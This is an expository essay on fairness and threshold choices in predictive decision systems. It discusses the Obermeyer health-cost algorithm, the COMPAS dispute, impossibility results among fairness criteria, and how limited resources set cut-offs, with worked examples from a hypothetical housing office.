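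The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of illnesses, accurate cost predictions underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic, mistrust of doctors and discrimination.

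In the simulation that produced the study's best-known figure, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation did not retrain the program. Better evidence on the effect of retraining comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different targets, then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

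| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the program is meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this was part of its purpose and call predicting costs a reasonable choice.

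The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. Black patients in that sample had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers tried a target that combined health with costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

After the study came out, New York's regulators told the maker, Optum, to stop using the program or produce evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", arguing that the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide enrolment, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The study's figures count against this defence. Black patients made up 19.2%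 of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

Later researchers have treated the case as a warning about targets in general. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed the usual checks on whether a measure is valid, because hospitals record it reliably. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a better check, a tool for comparing possible targets, which its developers tested on this problem with records from only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same problem to examine how the choice of inputs, as well as the target, affects which patients a model picks. *AI health literacy as a foundation for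 responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The algorithm's maker replicated the result nationally, which answers the concern about relying on one centre, but other companies' programs could still behave differently.

The case is strong evidence that the choice of target affects who gets help, but weaker evidence about who should choose it. Researchers with unusual access to the data discovered the fault, and correcting it took technical skill. If everyone agrees that the scheme is for the sickest patients, cost is a poor measure, and an expert can demonstrate that. If the hospital also wants to save money, somebody has to decide how many sicker patients it may pass over to do so. That person can use the experiment with three targets to see the options, but not to rank them.

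### Choices that are mainly technical

Some choices in training are far less significant. One sign of such a choice is that people with different values would agree on it once they knew its effects.

A program can't easily minimise a plain count of errors, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves the count the same, so the program can't tell which way to adjust the model. Technical staff instead minimise a smooth loss function, such as squared error or logarithmic loss, which changes gradually as the model changes. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, note that teams sometimes choose a loss because it is easy to compute. They also warn that an approximate method may give a result far from the best one without anyone knowing, unless the team works out how large the gap could be.

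Even the choice between two standard losses can involve a judgement about errors. Flores and colleagues explain that squared error averages the harm from mistakes over every possible cost-based cut-off, weighting each cut-off equally. Logarithmic loss also averages this harm over the cut-offs, but gives a cut-off *t* the weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). A cut-off of 10% counts almost three times as much as one of 50%, and a cut-off of 1% about 25 times as much. Logarithmic loss therefore gives more weight to decisions where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

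Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the cut-offs that someone might plausibly use, such as 5% to 20%. This seems a sensible way to involve stakeholders. A housing official may be unable to say whether a missed tenant is as bad as six wasted appointments or twelve, but may be quite sure that the number is between four and nineteen, which corresponds to cut-offs of 5% to 20%. Technical staff can then pick the model that performs best on average across that range.

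The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the model step by step during training. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared common optimisers, including SGD and Adam, on several sets of images. On CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, SGD tended to give higher accuracy and smaller accuracy gaps between groups than Adam. On Fitz17k, which contains skin images, Adam did better. The optimiser had a larger and more consistent effect on accuracy and fairness than the size of the model did. The choice of optimiser can therefore change who bears the errors, but nobody has a principled preference for one over another. If a council says it cares about the gap between groups, technical staff can try both and keep whichever does better.

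Regularisation is a similar case. It discourages a model from relying on patterns that may be due to chance, often by pulling its estimates towards the average. Suppose 40% of the tenants in each of two groups lose their homes, against 20% overall. The records cover 500 past tenants in one group and 20 in the other. A simple form of regularisation adds 20 imaginary tenants with the average risk to each group. The estimate becomes (200 + 4)/520, or 39%, for the large group and (8 + 4)/40, or 30%, for the small one. With an error-cost ratio of 2:1, the office would see everyone in the large group and nobody in the small one.

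Regularisation pulls estimates for small groups toward the average, for the good technical reason that eight cases out of 20 could easily be bad luck. But when a small group really differs from the average, its members bear the errors, and an official who sees only the overall accuracy won't notice. Technical staff can reasonably choose the amount of regularisation, provided they report how it affects small groups. The office could then decide to collect more records about those groups.

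De Unánue and Sobrino want stakeholders to choose the objective function. Taken literally, that would include the loss used in training, which most stakeholders have no reason to care about. The claim is more convincing if "objective function" means the target, the error costs and the measure the team uses to compare finished models.

### Putting every harm on one scale

The cut-off formula requires a common unit for lost homes and wasted appointments. Sometimes money is the obvious unit. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (Agosta and Horton, 2023) describes a factory where only 2% of the parts are good. Selling a good part gains 50 and selling a bad one loses 70, so the factory should sell a part when the chance that it is good exceeds 70/(70 + 50), or 58%. The gains and losses go to the same firm, which can reasonably count them all in money.

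Weighting aims is harder when they differ in kind. Agosta and Horton give the example of a hospital that can keep patients in longer to make sure they are cured, but risks running out of beds. They think that finding weights for such aims may be the hardest part of the work, but that a rough figure for something intangible is better than leaving it out. This is a fair point in favour of optimisation, because leaving an aim out in effect gives it a weight of zero.

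Technical staff can also check whether the weights matter before anyone argues about them. Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, examined experiments with new policies in Amazon's supply chain. One policy worsened both measures they considered, so no reasonable weights could justify it. Another was worth adopting if the company was willing to invest 100 or more in one measure for each unit of improvement in customer experience. Below 100, the decision depended on how highly the company valued that improvement. Limited capacity can also make the weights irrelevant. In most of the 9,000 configurations tested in *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), capacity determined the cut-off whatever the weights on safety, efficiency and equity.

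Adding up weighted harms is itself a moral position. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026), which is about electricity grids, describes the fairness built into optimisation as utilitarian, meaning that the best option has the greatest total welfare. A plain total does not depend on who bears the harm. If the housing office misses 130 tenants, the total is the same whether they are spread across the city or all live in one district. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) raises this concern about minorities with a lot at stake, since such an objective can favour an option that benefits many people and badly harms a few.

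The office could add a penalty for concentrated harm, but somebody would have to choose the size of the penalty. *The Axiom of Consent* adds that a numerical weight can't by itself settle questions of rights or compensation. For example, most people would not accept that a tenant's right to appeal against an eviction is worth some number of appointments.

Designers usually handle such claims with a constraint, a condition that every acceptable option must meet. Laufer and colleagues show that it matters a great deal whether a value is treated as a constraint or as the objective. A developer who must include a certain number of low-rent flats in a new building will tend to include exactly that number, because a constraint gives no reason to exceed the minimum. A city could pay private companies to run its buses, and they would maximise profit while providing the access to poor districts that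 their contracts required. Or the city could run the buses itself and maximise access within a budget. Both designs take account of access and cost, but residents could get very different services.

Laufer and colleagues also criticise optimisation for comparing only the options that somebody has put into the model. The housing office's system can identify the best 100 tenants to see, but it can't show that the city should hire more advisers or change its eviction rules instead. People may still treat the word "optimal" as a reason to adopt the result. Someone who chooses the weights but not the options therefore controls only part of the decision.

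### Estimating the weights from data

One objection to all this is that the weights need not be a political choice, because researchers can measure them. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, offers a method for judging figures such as population estimates. A decision-maker looks at a series of errors, each paired with the true figure, and rates how acceptable each one is from 0% to 100%. A regression then finds the loss function that best fits the answers. In its simple form, the loss is

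error^*a* × (true figure)^*b*,

where *a* is positive and *b* is negative.

The exponents make a large difference. Suppose an estimate is wrong by 500 people and *a* is 1. If *b* is 0, the error is equally bad for a town of 1,000 and a city of one million. If *b* is −1, the loss is the percentage error, which is 1,000 times as large for the town. If *b* is −0.5, the loss is about 32 times as large for the town.

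The regression can find the exponents that match one person's answers, but somebody still has to choose that person. Combining the answers of people who disagree is a further problem. Coleman assumes an impartial decision-maker with no interest in any particular area, and concludes that no single measure of accuracy is ideal because the result depends on who does the evaluating. Coleman also assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, but admits that this is not always true. For the housing office, treating both errors as equally bad would leave out the main question of how much worse it is to miss a tenant than to waste an appointment.

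Ng and Imbens consider two other ways to get weights from data. One is to look for weights that would explain all of an organisation's past decisions. There may be none, and if the past decisions were bad, the weights will reproduce them. The other is to predict what one aim is worth in terms of another, for example how much extra revenue Amazon would earn from faster delivery. They call this approach objective but add that often nobody can check the prediction. The approach also involves a value judgement, since it counts customers' convenience only to the extent that it makes the company money.

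Past decisions can be a misleading guide to how bad people think each error is. Suppose the housing office has always seen 100 tenants because it has advisers for only 100. According to the bands in the table, stopping there minimises harm only if missing a tenant is between two-thirds and one and a half times as bad as wasting an appointment. Hardly anyone in the office would agree with that. The ratio estimated from these decisions would reflect the office's budget, not what anyone thought about losing a home.

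## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

An error-cost ratio covers how bad each kind of mistake is, but not who should suffer it. Fairness criteria cover that, usually by requiring some rate to be the same in every group. Four rates come up most often. Suppose a court uses a score to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend.

- **Equal selection rates.** The court flags the same share of each group. This appeals to people who think that groups have an equal claim to a benefit, such as jobs or university places, or should carry an equal share of a burden.
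- **Equal false positive rates.** Among people who would not reoffend, the court flags the same share of each group. The concern is that harmless people should not run a greater risk of detention because of their race or sex.
- **Equal false negative rates.** Among people who would reoffend, the court misses the same share of each group. This criterion matters most where a flag brings help. At the housing office, it would give tenants who are about to lose their homes the same chance of an appointment whichever group they belong to. It amounts to equal recall, which the Allegheny County team compared between Black and white tenants.
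- **Equal precision.** Among the people the court flags, the same share of each group would reoffend. The concern is that a flag should mean the same thing for everyone, so that a judge has no reason to take it more seriously for one group than for another.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers equal selection rates a natural aim in hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. The other three criteria all seem reasonable for a court, so the conflict between them matters.

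### Why the rates conflict

Chouldechova showed that a single equation links the two error rates, precision and the base rate. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation comes from counting people. Take 1,000 defendants in group A, half of whom would reoffend. With a false negative rate of 0.3, the court flags 350 of those 500. With a precision of 0.6, these 350 make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it must also flag about 233 of the 500 who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.47.

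In group B, the base rate is 0.3. Among 1,000 defendants, with the same precision and false negative rate as in group A, the court correctly flags 210 of the 300 who would reoffend and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 who would not, a false positive rate of 0.20. Someone who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the court misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

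The court can remove this gap only by creating another one.

| What the court equalises | False positive rate (A / B) | False negative rate (A / B) | Precision (A / B) | Share flagged (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negatives | 47% / 20% | 30% / 30% | 60% / 60% | 58% / 35% |
| Precision and false positives | 20% / 20% | 70% / 30% | 60% / 60% | 25% / 35% |
| Both error rates | 47% / 47% | 30% / 30% | 60% / 39% | 58% / 54% |

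In the middle row, the court misses 200 more reoffenders in group A. In the bottom row, it flags 187 more harmless people in group B, and nobody in group A is better off. A court with a more accurate score could do better, but it can't equalise precision and both error rates at once as long as the base rates differ and the score makes mistakes.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cut-off. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who would reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who would not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

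A little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who would not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who would. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to

*x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so is the left-hand side. But the right-hand side is 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B. When base rates differ like this, all three conditions can hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the score is never wrong. Equal base rates also remove the conflict, but they don't guarantee a useful score, since a court could meet all three conditions by giving everybody the base rate as their score.

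Relaxing the three conditions slightly doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all of them only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer, so abandoning the algorithm would not remove the conflict.

### The dispute over COMPAS

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high",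 as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

The table below covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. The first two rows are worked out from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
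| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than Black ones to have had a low score.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now called Equivant), relied on precision. *Response to ProPublica*, a summary of the company's reply, objects that ProPublica chose statistics that ignored the different base rates. It argues that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both races, and ProPublica's own tables support this, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such scores reoffended. It also claims "accuracy equity", meaning that the score was about equally good at ranking Black and white defendants. The company's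 measure of this was roughly 0.7 overall, which means that a randomly chosen reoffender would have a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time.

Both sides were right about their own criterion. Chouldechova pointed out that with base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a score with equal precision must have unequal error rates. Her equation gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in false positive rates the difference in base rates explains. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for Black defendants as for white ones, the Black false positive rate would still have been 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants.

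Critics made two further objections to ProPublica's analysis, and neither removes the conflict. The first was that it should have counted only higher scores as predictions of reoffending, but Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates remained at a stricter cut-off. The second was that its two-year dataset included too many reoffenders. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It affected precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its accusation.

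A harder problem is that the base rates count arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between the groups' base rates comes from policing. Anyone who distrusts the base rates for this reason also has a reason to distrust equal precision, because it counts a flag as correct if the person is arrested.

### Whether one criterion is better justified

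Although the criteria conflict, choosing between them could still be a technical question rather than a political one. If one criterion is right and the others are mistaken, an expert could identify the right one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) takes roughly this position. It argues that the impossibility results mostly reveal conflicts among flawed criteria, and that it is better to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everybody.

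Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error rates mainly because they depend on people whose risk is far from the cut-off. Suppose that a court wrongly detains 100 of 500 harmless defendants, a false positive rate of 20%. The police then start arresting people from the same group for minor drug offences. This brings in another 500 harmless defendants, and the court releases them all because their risk is low. The false positive rate falls to 10%. The group is worse off and the court has not changed its standard, yet by this measure the court now treats the group more fairly. (The drug arrests are their example, with numbers added here.) They call this the problem of infra-marginality because, in their view, fairness depends on how the court treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the cut-off.

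They also estimated what equal false positive rates would require in Broward County, where about 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the court should detain defendants whose risk is above 25%. To equalise the false positive rates with the least overall harm, it would have to use a cut-off of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper's text gives these two figures the other way round, but its explanation makes sense only in this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants whom it should release under the 25% standard, and release some Black defendants whom it should detain. If most violent crime happens within communities, the Black neighbours of those released would bear much of the resulting harm.

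*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) similarly concludes that a well-known method for enforcing a fairness criterion often fails to produce the fair outcomes that motivated it and can harm the people it was supposed to protect.

Corbett-Davies and Goel don't think calibration is enough either. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone and ignore their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both races, but creditworthy Black applicants in poorer districts still can't get loans. Corbett-Davies and Goel also don't favour leaving out group membership. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that ignored sex would detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men it released.

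This is a strong case against treating equal error rates as a rule. It is a weaker case for taking the choice away from stakeholders, because the proposed alternative also depends on value judgements. Somebody has to decide that preventing one violent crime is worth detaining four people rather than two or ten. A single cut-off is best only if errors are equally harmful for everyone, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that they may not be. They mention that detaining a Black defendant might do more harm to society than detaining a white one, which might justify different cut-offs.

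In a rewritten version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) more explicitly treat fairness as a matter of policy and urge designers to recognise algorithms as "encoding policy choices". They contrast diabetes screening with college admissions. A clinic can test as many people as it likes and patients broadly want the same thing, so there is little to argue about. A college has a limited number of places, and people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. The researchers proved that, in admissions, several popular fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that another policy beats on both preparation and diversity. An expert who shows that a criterion has this flaw gives everyone who cares about those two aims a reason to drop it. Choosing among the remaining policies still means deciding how much preparation to give up for how much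 diversity.

Philosophers have looked for a more basic reason to prefer one criterion. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey in Communications of the ACM by one of the three people who proved the 2016 theorem, describes how widely they disagree. Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of these measures that bears on fairness. Hedden's reason is that a predictor that makes the best possible use of the evidence and ignores group membership can have unequal error rates even when the base rates are equal. Such a predictor does not seem unfair, so fairness can't require equal error rates. Robert Long also holds that procedural fairness requires calibration and that differences in error rates are irrelevant to it. Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz think the answer depends on whether one group ends up worse off than another.

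Deborah Hellman replies that calibration concerns what we should believe, whereas fairness concerns what we do. A court can correctly believe that a defendant has a 30% risk and still act unfairly on that belief. Hellman suggests comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, since a difference may mean that the decision-maker weighs the two errors differently for each. ProPublica counted 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5, and 349 and 461 among white defendants, a ratio of about 0.8. But in the invented example with equal precision and equal false negative rates, the ratio is about 1.6 in both groups, even though the false positive rates are 47% and 20%. Hellman's test would therefore flag COMPAS as possibly unfair but not the invented score, while anyone who insisted on equal false positive rates would object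 to both.

Other defenders of equal error rates appeal to consequences. Moritz Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal rates gives organisations a reason to collect better data about the groups they predict badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel offer a good counterexample from Broward County. Their model ranked Black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than white defendants, so worse data did not explain the higher false positive rate for Black defendants. They could lower that rate to the level for white defendants by making the predictions for Black defendants worse, until the scores were barely better than chance.

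Some of these arguments are better than others, and a public body choosing a criterion should hear them. But the disagreement is about whether fairness lies in the evidence, the procedure or the results, and technical staff have no special training in that question. If there is a right answer, a statistician is no more likely to know it than a judge or a defendant. The survey also cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's observation that different criteria reflect different people's positions. An official who relies on the score wants it to mean what it appears to mean, while a defendant wants to avoid being wrongly flagged.

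### Fairness at almost no cost in accuracy

There would also be less need for a political choice if making a system fairer barely reduced its accuracy. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested this in four settings where an organisation could help or inspect only a limited number of cases.

In Johnson County, Kansas, the list was 500 people with a history of mental-health needs who were at risk of going back to jail, and the researchers compared racial groups. In San Jose, California, which had too few inspectors to visit all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties every year, they compared richer and poorer neighbourhoods. In El Salvador, the list was 10,000 students at risk of dropping out, and the researchers compared students who were old for their grade with the rest.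 The fourth setting was a simulated programme to help 1,000 teachers' funding requests on the American website DonorsChoose, where they compared poorer and richer schools.

The researchers chose equal recall as their criterion because all four programmes were meant to help people. They ranked each group separately and selected people from the top of each list, *k* in total, so as to find the same share of true cases in each group. Since nobody knows the true cases in advance, they used one period's records to work out how many places each group should get and tested the result on a later period.

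Before the correction, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the gap in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The correction greatly reduced these gaps and changed precision by less than one percentage point in every setting. Statistical tests found no clear difference in precision, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84, but such tests can miss a real difference when there are few periods to compare. The small size of the change is therefore better evidence than the p-values that the correction had little effect on precision. Still, one percentage point of a list of 10,000 students is 100 students.

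Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that making the list fairer loses little accuracy because the list is short. People just above and just below a high cut-off are almost equally likely to be true cases, so swapping some of them makes little difference. They expect a larger loss where an organisation goes further down the list, or where the records predict much less well for one group. The Communications of the ACM survey mentions other studies that found trade-offs between equity and efficiency in distributing scarce resources, so the result may not hold everywhere.

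Even where it holds, it concerns a conflict between accuracy and one fairness criterion, whereas the impossibility results concern conflicts among the criteria. To illustrate the difference, suppose the housing office's 1,000 tenants live in two districts of 500, with 120 true cases in the north and 80 in the south. The office has 100 appointments, and precision is 70% in both districts however it divides the appointments between them.

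| Division of appointments (north / south) | True cases found | Recall (north / south) | Share of tenants seen (north / south) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 42 + 28 = 70 | 35% / 35% | 12% / 8% |
| 50 / 50 | 35 + 35 = 70 | 29% / 44% | 10% / 10% |

Under both divisions, the office finds 70 tenants who would otherwise lose their homes, so neither is more accurate. The first gives tenants in trouble an equal chance of help in either district, and the second treats the districts equally as a whole. The choice between them determines who gets ten of the appointments. Because accuracy is the same, the office has to make that choice on a value judgement.

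Somebody also has to choose which groups to compare. El Salvador's education ministry was worried about differences by age, by sex and between urban and rural areas, but the study equalised recall only for age. Making a system fairer on one of these dimensions could make it less fair on another. The researchers say that the priorities of policy-makers and stakeholders guided which group differences they measured in the four projects, so the projects are not evidence for leaving such choices to technical staff.

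### Finding the available trade-offs

Where aims do conflict, people can choose sensibly only if they know their options. The useful options are the models on the Pareto frontier, which cannot be improved on one aim without getting worse on another.

Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, examines how technical staff search for these options. In what Champion calls a biased search, they build priorities into the search, for instance by giving accuracy three times the weight of equal selection rates, and the program looks for the best model under those priorities. In an unbiased search, the program pursues all the aims at once without ranking them, and maps as much of the frontier as it can. ("Biased" here only means steered in some direction.)

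Champion argues that biased and unbiased searches both reliably find options on the frontier, so accuracy and fairness don't determine which to use. The evidence includes a comparison by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, who predicted people's salaries while trying to limit differences between groups. The unbiased search did better in some regions of the frontier when the groups were men and women, and the biased search did better in some regions when the groups were races. Champion says a biased search is quicker if you want one model and already know your priorities, while an unbiased search gives finer control over the trade-off, maps the whole frontier more efficiently and is easier to update when new data arrive.

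Most of this seems a matter for technical staff, like the choice of optimiser. Champion discusses a related choice that matters more for stakeholders, which is whether they state their priorities before the search or see a range of models first. A city council asked in advance how much accuracy it would give up for equal recall may not know. If it sees ten models, it may notice that the first few steps towards equal recall barely reduce accuracy and the next one reduces it a lot. Champion notes that such bends in the frontier are useful to people who can't state their preferences precisely. If technical staff choose the priorities and present only the resulting model, the council can accept or reject it but can't see what it is giving up.

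### Harms that the criteria leave out

Narayanan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, has come to think that the whole debate misses the most important harms. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) asks us to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial difference in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. Defendants might still be unable to understand or challenge their scores. None of the four criteria would measure either problem, because each one only compares groups.

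Hiring software is Narayanan's main example. Vendors routinely commission bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists testing one program that rates applicants from videos got much higher scores for the same video by digitally adding a bookshelf to the background. A program that scored everyone at random could pass a test of equal selection rates, but it would still waste applicants' time and demean them. Narayanan points out that employers mostly use these tools for low-paid work such as retail and call centres. Comparing groups within a single system would not reveal that pattern.

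Narayanan finds similar limits in welfare. Several governments have used automated systems with faulty data to accuse people of fraud, without giving them a chance to appeal. One such scandal brought down the Dutch government. Making false accusations equally common across groups would still have left people unable to appeal.

One can reply that researchers already study these problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* includes both comparative complaints, that a system treats some people worse than others, and non-comparative ones, that it treats people badly however it treats others. It treats the choice between calling the second kind "fairness" or "justice" as mostly terminological. Narayanan accepts that such work exists but argues that comparisons between groups have dominated the field and the audits that grew out of it. Narayanan also credits the movement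 with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV-screening program that was biased against women. Narayanan still considers unequal error rates a useful warning sign, but objects to making equal error rates a target that a system has to hit.

This criticism supports the view that fairness is political, but it also makes the choice of a criterion look less important. Narayanan suspects that mathematical fairness appealed to people partly because it seemed to turn disputes about redistribution into technical problems, and concludes that "this depoliticization is a mirage". On this account, how strongly to correct for differences between groups is a question of values that people have to settle through politics. But they also have to decide whether to predict at all, what to do with the prediction and how somebody can appeal against it. For example, a panel of job applicants who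 could choose only between equal selection rates and equal precision would have no way to object that the video program doesn't work.

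## Thresholds set by limited resources

Suppose the housing office can afford two advisers, each with time for 50 tenants. Then *k* is 100 whatever the model predicts, and the model only affects which 100 tenants are at the top of the list. The table below compares the recall of the existing model with that of a perfect one for four budgets.

| Advisers | *k* | Recall of the existing model | Recall of a perfect model |
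|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 55% | 100% |
| 8 | 400 | 80% | 100% |

With two advisers, most of the missed cases are due to the budget. The office misses 130 of the 200 tenants who will lose their homes, but even a perfect model would miss 100, because there are only 100 appointments. Better predictions could help at most 30 more tenants.

According to De Unánue and Sobrino, a model is good or bad only for a given level of resources. It therefore matters who set that level and why.

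### When capacity and error costs disagree

The cut-off set by a budget will rarely match the one set by weighing the two kinds of error. If the office thinks that missing a tenant is four times as bad as wasting an appointment, its cut-off should be 20% and it should see 400 tenants, but it can see only 100. By its own standard, the other 300 should also get appointments, but they won't, and 90 of them will lose their homes.

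The office can also have more appointments than it should fill. If it thought the two errors equally bad, it would want to see only 100 tenants, and with eight advisers it should leave 300 appointments unfilled. In general, it should go down the list until it runs out of appointments or the risk falls below the cut-off based on how bad it considers each error.

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, offer a way to measure how much benefit is lost when resources are short. Net benefit is the number of true cases found, minus a penalty for each false positive. If four false positives cancel out one true case, seeing 400 tenants has a net benefit of 160 − 240/4 = 100, and seeing 100 tenants has one of 70 − 30/4 = 62.5. By limiting the office to 100 tenants, the budget therefore removes more than a third of the benefit that the model could deliver.

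Singh and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care. With only three beds, the hospital can achieve less benefit. It can recover some of the lost benefit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but a false positive then does more harm. The housing office could similarly hire agency advisers. The 20% cut-off assumed that losing a home is five times as bad as losing an hour of an adviser's time. If an agency adviser's hour costs 50% more, the cut-off for those appointments is 30%. Agency advisers should then see the tenants ranked 101st to 200th, who have a 40% risk, but not the next 200, who have a 25% risk.

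An official who receives only a list of 100 names learns none of this. Technical staff can easily report the two cut-offs and the number of people between them, and that number is good evidence to show whoever controls the budget.

### Better predictions or more places

If technical staff take *k* as given, they can help more people only by improving the model. With 100 appointments, a perfect model would reach 30 more true cases than the existing one, while doubling the appointments and keeping the existing model would reach 40 more. Since 40% of the tenants ranked 101st to 200th are true cases, perfect prediction is worth 75 extra appointments. A more realistic improvement, from 70 true cases to 75, would be worth about 13 appointments, or a quarter of an adviser.

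The comparison depends on how many advisers the office already has. If it had four, a perfect model would help it reach 90 more true cases, while doubling the appointments again would help it reach only 50 more. Nobody can build a perfect model, but the example shows that adding appointments is not always the better investment.

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studies this comparison mathematically. A planner has enough of some good, such as tutoring, for a share α of the population, and uses a model to predict how much each person would gain from it. Perdomo divides the benefit of a small increase in α by the benefit of a small improvement in the model, and calls the result the prediction-access ratio. In the simplest case, the ratio is

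γ/α,

where γ is the square root of the share of the variation in people's gains that the model explains. If there are places for 5% of people and the model explains 16% of the variation, the ratio is 0.4/0.05 = 8. More places are then the better investment unless they cost over eight times as much as a comparable improvement in prediction. When places are scarce, even quite a poor model is good enough to act on.

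Perdomo limits this result to goods that benefit most of the people who might receive them, and to planners who know their costs. The result does not cover invasive medical tests, which harm some patients, and it would be a poor guide for a court, where more capacity could mean more people in jail.

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied a related question using the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long each would be out of work, then tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of the cases were long-term unemployment, which in Germany means more than a year without work.

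If the employment service had contacted the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk, it would have found 28% of the long-term unemployed. Contacting 25% would have found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, it would have needed places for roughly 40% of all jobseekers, far more than the 15% who were actually at risk.

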